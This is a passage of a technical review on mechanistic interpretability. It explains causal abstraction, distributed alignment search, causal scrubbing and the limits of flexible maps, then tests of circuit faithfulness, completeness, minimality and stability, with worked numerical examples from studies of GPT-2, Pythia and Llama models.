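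To test s → t, we make two swaps. We first run the base input with s set to its value from the source input, and record the activation at t. We then put that activation into a fresh run. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2025) calls this a recursive interchange intervention and shows that path patching is one example.

*Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026) describes such a test on a model that must carry out two actions in a row. In one pair of problems, the recipient reaches 2 after the first action and then adds 3, while the donor reaches 12 and ends at 11. If the swap transfers the donor's intermediate state, the model should answer 15 (12 + 3) on the recipient problem. An answer of 11 would mean that the swap had transferred the donor's final answer. Across 16 pairs, eight layers and three positions, none of the 384 swaps gave the predicted answer, though some changed the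 output. Each swap replaced the activation at only one token, so the model could still hold the intermediate state across several tokens.

### When an algorithm abstracts a network

Causal abstraction is the general theory behind these tests. Let τ be a function that translates the state of the network into values of the algorithm's variables, and let ω match each intervention i on the network to one on the algorithm. The algorithm is an exact abstraction if, for every such intervention,

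τ(network after i) = algorithm after ω(i).

We get the same result whether we intervene on the network and then translate, or translate first and make the matching change to the algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this agreement alone doesn't show where the network represents each variable. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, gives each variable a separate group of neurons that doesn't overlap with the others.

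Trained networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. On a balanced yes-or-no task, neurons with no role can score about 50%, because swapping their values leaves the answer unchanged, and the algorithm predicts no change for many swaps.

In 2021, Geiger and colleagues tested an algorithm for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The algorithm compares matching words, combines the results into relations between phrases, and works up to whole sentences. They trained two networks on the task. BERT, a 2018 language model, reached 88% accuracy, and an older type of recurrent network reached 46%. For each step of the algorithm, they tried swaps between every pair among 1,000 examples and looked for the largest set within which every swap worked.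 BERT had a sizeable set for almost every step, and the recurrent network's sets were much smaller.

The algorithm therefore describes BERT only on some inputs. The researchers chose each set after seeing which swaps worked, so its members may have nothing else in common. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) builds a similar graph from 512 prompts and checks whether the model's own features distinguish inputs that fit the hypothesis from inputs that don't.

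### Learning where a variable is

So far we have assumed that a variable has its own neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example where it doesn't. A network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. It computes

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

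and answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. Swapping in the source's x₁ should make the answer "true", but swapping h₁ gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is "false". The two hidden values are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. If we rotate them back, swap the first coordinate and restore the rotation, the sum is 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88, and the answer is "true".

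Distributed alignment search learns the rotation:

1. Choose a layer and the number of dimensions k for the variable.
2. Rotate the base and source activations with the same matrix.
3. Replace the first k coordinates of the base with those of the source.
4. Rotate the result back and let the network finish its run.
5. Adjust the matrix by gradient descent to bring the output closer to the algorithm's prediction, without changing the network's weights.

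*Interpretability at Scale*, also from 2023, describes a version that learns k as well and applies it to Alpaca, a much larger language model.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried the method on a small network that takes four objects and decides whether the first two and the last two have the same relation, either both matching or both differing. The proposed algorithm has one variable for each comparison. In the first layer, the learned rotation scored 100%, while a search through groups of whole neurons scored 60%. By the third layer, the rotation scored about 50%, which is chance. These scores are the best of three runs, measured on the same pairs used to train the rotation.

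The swap tests above can't distinguish neurons that hold a + b from neurons that hold a and b separately, because both give 12. To separate these cases, Geiger, Wu and colleagues looked for a second rotation that would isolate one input within the directions they had found. In the matching task they failed to isolate the first object (51%), so those directions seem to hold the comparison itself.

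A BERT model gave the opposite result. It judged sentences that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". The first search found a perfect match for a variable recording whether one word implies the other, but the second search isolated a single word with 97% to 98% accuracy. BERT was storing the two words at that point, and later layers could compute the relation between them.

### Causal scrubbing

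Interchange interventions change a variable and check that the output changes as predicted. Causal scrubbing, which Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues introduced in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, replaces activations in ways that shouldn't affect the output under the hypothesis, and checks that it stays the same. In the network that adds three numbers, suppose the input is (1, 2, 3). We replace the activation that supposedly holds s with its value on a random input whose first two numbers also add up to 3, such as (0, 3, 8). We replace the activation for c with its value on another input whose third number is 3, and fill the rest of the network with activations from unrelated inputs. If the hypothesis is right, the output is still 6.

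The method would detect the network with a spare copy of s. The proposed algorithm has no role for the copy, s′, so replacing it with its value on any other input should not change the output. But on the base input (1, 2, 3, 4), giving s′ its value from the source input, 9, raises the output from 10 to 16.

For a language model, the usual score is the share of its performance that it keeps after the replacements. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes using the method to refine an explanation of how a small language model performs induction, and to study how another model checks whether parentheses balance. A high score means little if the hypothesis is vague. For example, a hypothesis that treats the whole network as one step always passes, because it leaves no internal activation to replace.

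### A flexible enough map fits almost anything

Distributed alignment search uses rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible map between activations and variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without a limit on the map, any algorithm is an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
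- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- Every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

In the addition example, each input has its own activation, so a complicated map can identify the input from it, compute a + b and output the result as a coordinate. After a swap combines s = 9 with the rest of the base input (1, 2, 3), the map only has to return some activation that makes the network output 12, such as the one for (6, 6, 0). The test then succeeds because the map computes a + b, even if the network never does.

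To test whether such maps can be learned in practice, Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation with a reversible neural network. On the matching task, rotations again did worse in the third layer, but the more flexible map did almost perfectly in every layer. This removed the difference between layers that had seemed to show where the network holds each comparison. The flexible map scored over 80% even on a network with random weights.

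They then used the indirect object task to test Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Only the two largest models learned the task, but the flexible map scored 100% on untrained models of every size. This goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. The largest model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map was almost perfect throughout training. The score with a rotation rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

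Flexible maps sometimes failed. On the matching task, they scored only about 50% for an algorithm whose variable was the identity of the first object. On the indirect object task, a map trained on one set of names scored poorly on sentences with other names.

### Which maps to allow

One reply is to allow only rotations or other linear maps, on the assumption that networks store variables as directions. The Pythia results make this restriction attractive, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify preferring linear maps. Even the rotation sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that the rotation had learned part of the task.

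Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem but argue that it shows less than it seems to. If a map gives reliable control over the network, they are willing to say the network implements the algorithm, but they also want a good explanation to predict what happens on new inputs. If a child solves the matching task with shapes and faces by comparing each pair, we expect the same method to work with arrows. By this standard, the map that failed on new names did not explain how the model identifies indirect objects.

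Linear maps can also mislead. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine a language model with an extra neuron that records whether a subject is male or female but affects nothing later. Suppose this neuron is −2 for "the man" and 2 for "the woman". A separate direction controls the verb, with positive values giving "are" and negative values giving "is", and it is −1 for both subjects. We run the model on "the man" but replace the value along the diagonal between these two directions with the value from "the woman". The difference of 4 in the gender neuron becomes a change of 2 in both numbers, so (−2, −1) becomes (0, 1), and the model continues "the man" with "are". The swap makes gender appear to control the verb.

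The arithmetic is the same as in Makelov and colleagues' example, but their patch worked through a normally inactive unit. Here the model uses the verb direction all the time, so checking for unused directions would not reveal the problem.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues found this pattern in a more plausible case, two-digit addition in Llama-3.1-8B. The proposed algorithm has a variable for carrying the one. The carry is 1 in 27 + 64 = 91 and 0 in 18 + 11 = 29, so replacing the first carry with the second should change the answer from 91 to 81. They could not find such a variable using rotations. With a slightly more flexible linear map, which can also stretch and skew two of the rotated dimensions, the swaps gave the predicted answers in most held-out cases.

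But when they removed those two dimensions, the model's accuracy on addition only fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1%. They acknowledge that self-repair could hide some of the damage. They could also use the same information about carrying to change answers by amounts other than 10, which is harder to reconcile with a real carry variable.

The held-out problems resembled the training problems, so testing on them isn't enough to rule out such a map. Removing the directions tests whether the model needs them, and trying a different kind of input tests whether the map still works.

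A failed search is also hard to interpret. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) found no support for a simple account of carrying, either with a learned set of carry directions or by transferring activations directly. It cautions that the network could still contain the information.

### Several algorithms can pass

Even without a complicated map, the tests may not single out one algorithm. Suppose a network holds a, b and c in three separate neurons and adds all three in a single step. Swapping the neurons for a and b together gives the output predicted by (a + b) + c. Likewise, swapping those for a and c fits (a + c) + b, and swapping those for b and c fits a + (b + c). All three algorithms score 100%, although the network never computes an intermediate sum. A researcher could discover this by also searching for a, b and c separately.

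Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, cite an earlier proof that one network can match several algorithms and one algorithm can match several circuits. They therefore treat a match as necessary but not sufficient for showing that a network uses an algorithm. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* gives an example in a toy network. Noising and denoising tests picked out one set of nodes as the best explanation, but several circuits with those nodes and different connections between them scored identically.

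Sun and Toneva ask the easier question of whether two models use the same algorithm, without identifying the algorithm. They make variants of each model by changing parts outside its circuit, which should leave its algorithm unchanged. They check whether a model's internal representations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. The score is 1 if each is closer about half the time, as expected when the two models use the same algorithm, and 0 if the model's own variant is always closer.

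They first tried this on transformers built to follow six known algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 once. Four of the algorithms sort the list and two count its elements. The score averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between a sorting algorithm and a counting one.

On the indirect object task, scores averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies, which found one circuit in GPT-2 small and medium and a different one across the Pythia models. But Sun and Toneva used those published circuits to decide which components they could change. If a circuit omits an important component, some of the variants may no longer use the original algorithm.

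## How stable and complete recovered circuits are

When Wang and colleagues published the indirect object circuit, they proposed three tests for missing and unnecessary components, and later papers still use them.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let M be the full model and C a circuit. F(S) is the average logit difference when we ablate everything outside the set S, and S \ K is S without the components in K. The three tests are:

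- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- Completeness: |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| should be small for every set K of components in the circuit.
- Minimality: for every component v in the circuit, some set K of its other components should make |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| large.

Suppose a network has four components, p, q, r and n. The output is 3 if at least one of p and q is intact, plus 0.5 if r is intact, and n has no effect. The full model outputs 3.5. For minimality, the table gives the score of each circuit's weakest component under the most favourable K.

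| Circuit | Faithfulness gap | Largest completeness gap | Weakest component's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3 |
| p, q | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| p, q, n | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| p, q, r | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The first three circuits are equally faithful. But if we remove p, the first circuit's output falls to 0, while the full model still gives 3.5 because it has q. Minimality needs the set K for the same reason. Removing q from the second circuit affects the output only when p is missing too.

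The indirect object circuit had a faithfulness gap of 0.46, so it kept 87% of the model's logit difference of 3.56. Completeness gaps were small when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole groups such as the name movers, but reached 3.09 when they searched for the worst sets. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' ablation of all 144 heads, the removed set is the whole circuit and the gap is about 1.1. Every head passed the minimality test, though some changed the logit difference by only about 1%.

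A smaller circuit, which left out the backup and negative name movers and kept only some of the early heads, had a faithfulness gap of 0.1, better than the larger circuit's. But removing random sets or whole groups of heads showed that the smaller circuit was less complete.

### The cost of an exact answer

Testing completeness exactly would mean evaluating both the circuit and the model with each subset of the circuit's 26 heads removed, and there are about 67 million subsets. Finding the smallest faithful circuit could mean searching all 2 × 10⁴³ sets of GPT-2 small's heads. Halpern proved that a related search, identifying an actual cause, is NP-complete.

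Automatic methods therefore take shortcuts, such as removing one connection at a time until no further removal is acceptable. The result may not be the smallest circuit. Suppose a behaviour survives if connections x and y are both intact, or if connection z is. A search that removes z first must then keep both x and y, although z alone would have been enough. A search that tests x first ends with only z.

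### How a good score can leave early causes out

Denoising a late component can restore the behaviour without its early causes, as in the "Nobel Peace" example, so a circuit that omits those causes can still score well. Noising everything outside the circuit reveals the omission, because the late component then receives the wrong signal. Similarly, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that restoring a circuit's clean activations lets information in through connections that the circuit omits.

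Even noising doesn't test the parts of the network that the researcher leaves intact. Wang and colleagues ablated only attention heads, so their 87% measures how well 26 heads perform with every MLP layer intact. Noising also misses causes that are the same on both prompts. The mean activations that Wang and colleagues used came from sentences with the same grammar, so they preserved whatever information the model uses to predict that a name should come next.

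Miller and colleagues demonstrate this with a compiled transformer that outputs, at each position, the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One head needs the current position, which it reads directly from the input. This signal is the same at a given position on every prompt, so replacing it with its value from another prompt has no effect, but setting it to zero removes it.

Conmy and colleagues had counted that connection as part of the correct circuit, which is why ACDC and two other search methods seemed to do poorly with corrupted prompts. When Miller and colleagues graded the methods only on the connections that matter under that kind of ablation, all three recovered the circuits of both compiled programs perfectly.

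### Changing the ablation or the metric

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies, which had all tested circuits in different ways. To see how much this mattered, they kept the indirect object circuit fixed and varied the test. Scores were substantially higher when they ablated connections instead of whole heads. Scores were lower when they used values from individual corrupted prompts instead of averages, or ablated at every token position rather than only those the circuit leaves out. The version closest to Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, with particular connections at particular positions, had a median score well above 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.

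The order of averaging also matters. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3.2 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 93%, but averaging the two prompts' percentages, 80% and 200%, gives 140%. On some real prompts, the percentage was in the tens of thousands. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) attributes such extremes mostly to the formula, since the worst scores tend to occur where the model shows the behaviour only weakly. Less extreme variation still matters, because a good average can hide prompts on which the circuit overshoots the model's logit difference and others on which it falls short.

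These choices also affect which circuit a search finds. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) ran gradient-based searches on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small with 15,840 combinations of settings, including the ablation, the corrupted prompts and the metric. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit. To compare two circuits, Mahale divided the number of connections they share by the number that appear in either. The median overlap was 0.04. Early layers dominated 47.9% of the circuits and late layers 43.6%, so a claim about how far back the important causes lie could depend on the settings.

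This disagreement is partly due to size, since the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. But even among circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs differed in whether early, middle or late layers dominated. The study covers one task in one small model, and many of the smallest circuits performed the task barely better than chance, so these figures don't show how much good circuits would differ.

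### Resampling the prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, kept the method fixed and changed the data. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on indirect objects, subject–verb agreement and the year task. For each, they resampled the original prompts with replacement to make 100 datasets and searched for a circuit in each one. The average overlap between circuits was 0.56, compared with 0.79 for newly generated datasets and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts.

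Surprisingly, paraphrasing the prompts changed the circuits less than resampling them did. Resampling with replacement leaves out about 37% of the original prompts and repeats others, which may explain some of the gap. The average for paraphrases also excludes subject–verb agreement, so the two averages are not strictly comparable.

Méloux and colleagues traced some of the instability to individual connections. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact effect across prompts was often about half its mean. With EAP, the gradient estimate, it often exceeded the mean. Averaging over more prompts reduces this noise. If the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 100 prompts leaves a standard error of 10% of the mean. A strong connection should then stay in the circuit, but one near the threshold may enter or leave it. This would be consistent with *Seeing Through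 Circuits*, a 2026 paper on image models, in which circuits became steadily more stable as the dataset grew.

Changing the search settings had larger effects. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, the overlap with a reference circuit fell as low as 0.07. But the circuits for the indirect object task were tiny and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so their instability is weak evidence about circuits that do match the model. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap across at least 100 resampled datasets is above 0.8.

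A connection can be stable across settings without being important. In *CIRCUS* (2026), only 2.5% of connections appeared under all 25 settings tested, and a connection's stability correlated only weakly with its effect when ablated (rank correlation 0.29).

### Different circuits for the same computation

If two searches return different circuits, the model may be using two mechanisms, or the searches may have found different parts of one. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tried to tell which, using a copying task. The model sees five words, a target word and ten unrelated words, then the first five words again, and should predict the target. The task stays the same whether the words are common or rare.

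One study divided words into four frequency bands, added a mixed condition, and ran ACDC three times per condition in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, producing 75 circuits. In the largest model, average overlap was 0.39 between circuits from the same band and 0.37 between circuits from different bands. The low overlap between bands is therefore weak evidence for separate mechanisms.

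They then took the connections common to all five conditions and added those found for only one band. The added connections improved accuracy on other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on the band they came from, which suggests they were not specialized for rare words. In models with more than 70 million parameters, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the connections common to all five and a full circuit.

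In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words scored 92.1% on common words, but circuits found with common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to the rarer-word circuits being larger and containing most of the connections in the common-word circuits. On a subject–verb agreement task, connections again transferred well between frequency bands, but the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

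One study tested whether its method could detect separate mechanisms by training small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue at the start of the prompt. One rule was to copy a word from the prompt, and the other was to answer from a memorised table. In six models, ablations confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and the table on MLPs. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 and circuits for different rules by 0.21. Adding connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. This is a useful test against a known answer, but it establishes only which groups of components matter, not the correct list of connections.

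Mahale disputes that different circuits are interchangeable. In Mahale's study, whether one circuit answered a prompt correctly barely predicted whether another would, even among large circuits that were right about 95% of the time. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that pairs of their circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of prompts in the four larger models. These rates don't settle whether the circuits are interchangeable, because two circuits that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of prompts even if their errors were unrelated. The transfer experiments are better evidence, but they compare circuits from one method at one threshold, while Mahale varied both.

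Changing the sentence template may affect the recovered circuit more than changing the words within the template. Wu, Tonin and Cevher found two groups of templates for subject–verb agreement whose circuits in GPT-2 small had almost no connections in common. They conclude that the model uses different circuits for different templates. The copying experiment shows why low overlap alone isn't enough to establish this, so a circuit from one group should also be tested on the other group's sentences.

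### Circuits that recur but are not specific

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared circuits across both tasks and examples. They used six tasks, including addition, indirect objects and school science questions, and five models with two to four billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they kept the top-scoring 10% of heads and MLP layers. A task's circuit included the components kept for at least half of its examples. They repeated this with individual MLP neurons.

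Reuse was measured as the share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. Specificity was measured by setting a task's circuit to zero and comparing the loss of accuracy on that task with the average loss on the same task when each of the other tasks' circuits was removed.

| Unit and scoring method | Median reuse | Extra loss from removing the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
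| Heads and MLP layers, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP layers, relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Whole components recur across examples, but removing another task's circuit harms performance on a task almost as much as removing the task's own circuit. Neurons are far more specific to a task, but few recur across examples. Learned features in Gemma-2-2B behaved much like neurons, so splitting components into features did not produce units that were both task-specific and consistent across examples.

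In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP layers. Such a component can pass a test of necessity because the model needs it for almost everything. Changing the scoring method also altered the circuits more than changing the task did. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, while circuits for the same task from the two scoring methods had an overlap of 0.23.

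These results can be consistent with the copying experiment, where circuits varied even within one frequency band, because the studies counted different units. Li and Subramani counted components, while Bayat Makou and colleagues counted connections, and two circuits can contain the same heads and MLP layers with different connections between them. The choice of unit also affects accuracy. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing connection of the components in the common core, instead of only the selected ones, the core's accuracy rose from 0.12–0.62 to 0.51–0.99.

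Both studies give reasons not to infer a mechanism from a list of components. Different sets of components can support the same computation, and circuits may share components because those components are general-purpose, not because the circuits use the same algorithm. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping the connections that recur, which removes much of the noise. Li and Subramani's results suggest also testing the remaining connections on unrelated tasks.

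### Checks for a cause several steps back

To check an early component, we first repeat the search on new prompts and see whether the component still appears. The search should use corrupted prompts that change the signal we think the component carries. Otherwise, even a stable search will miss the component.

We then need to ablate the component together with others that may do the same job. Wang and colleagues often had to remove the rest of a head's group before the head's own contribution became clear, and conditional co-ablation can suggest which other components to include. Removing several components at once damages any network, so we need a baseline to compare the result with. Li and Subramani used a random set with the same numbers of heads and MLP layers, drawn from outside the circuit. Repeating the ablation on an unrelated task can show whether the component matters specifically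 to this behaviour.

New prompts can also test what the early component is supposed to detect. If GPT-2 small rules out a name because its early heads signal a repetition, repeating the right name should lead to more wrong answers. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives away the drink, so that the right answer, Mary, was also repeated. The average logit difference between Mary and John fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model favored "John" 23.4% of the time. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the model favored "John" only 0.4% of the time, so the extra sentence alone does not explain the errors.

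The prediction was based on the proposed role of heads several steps before the output, and it held on sentences unlike those used to find them. Its success doesn't confirm every step between those heads and the output. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which never happens in the original sentences, and Wang and colleagues did not work out how the rest of the circuit responded.
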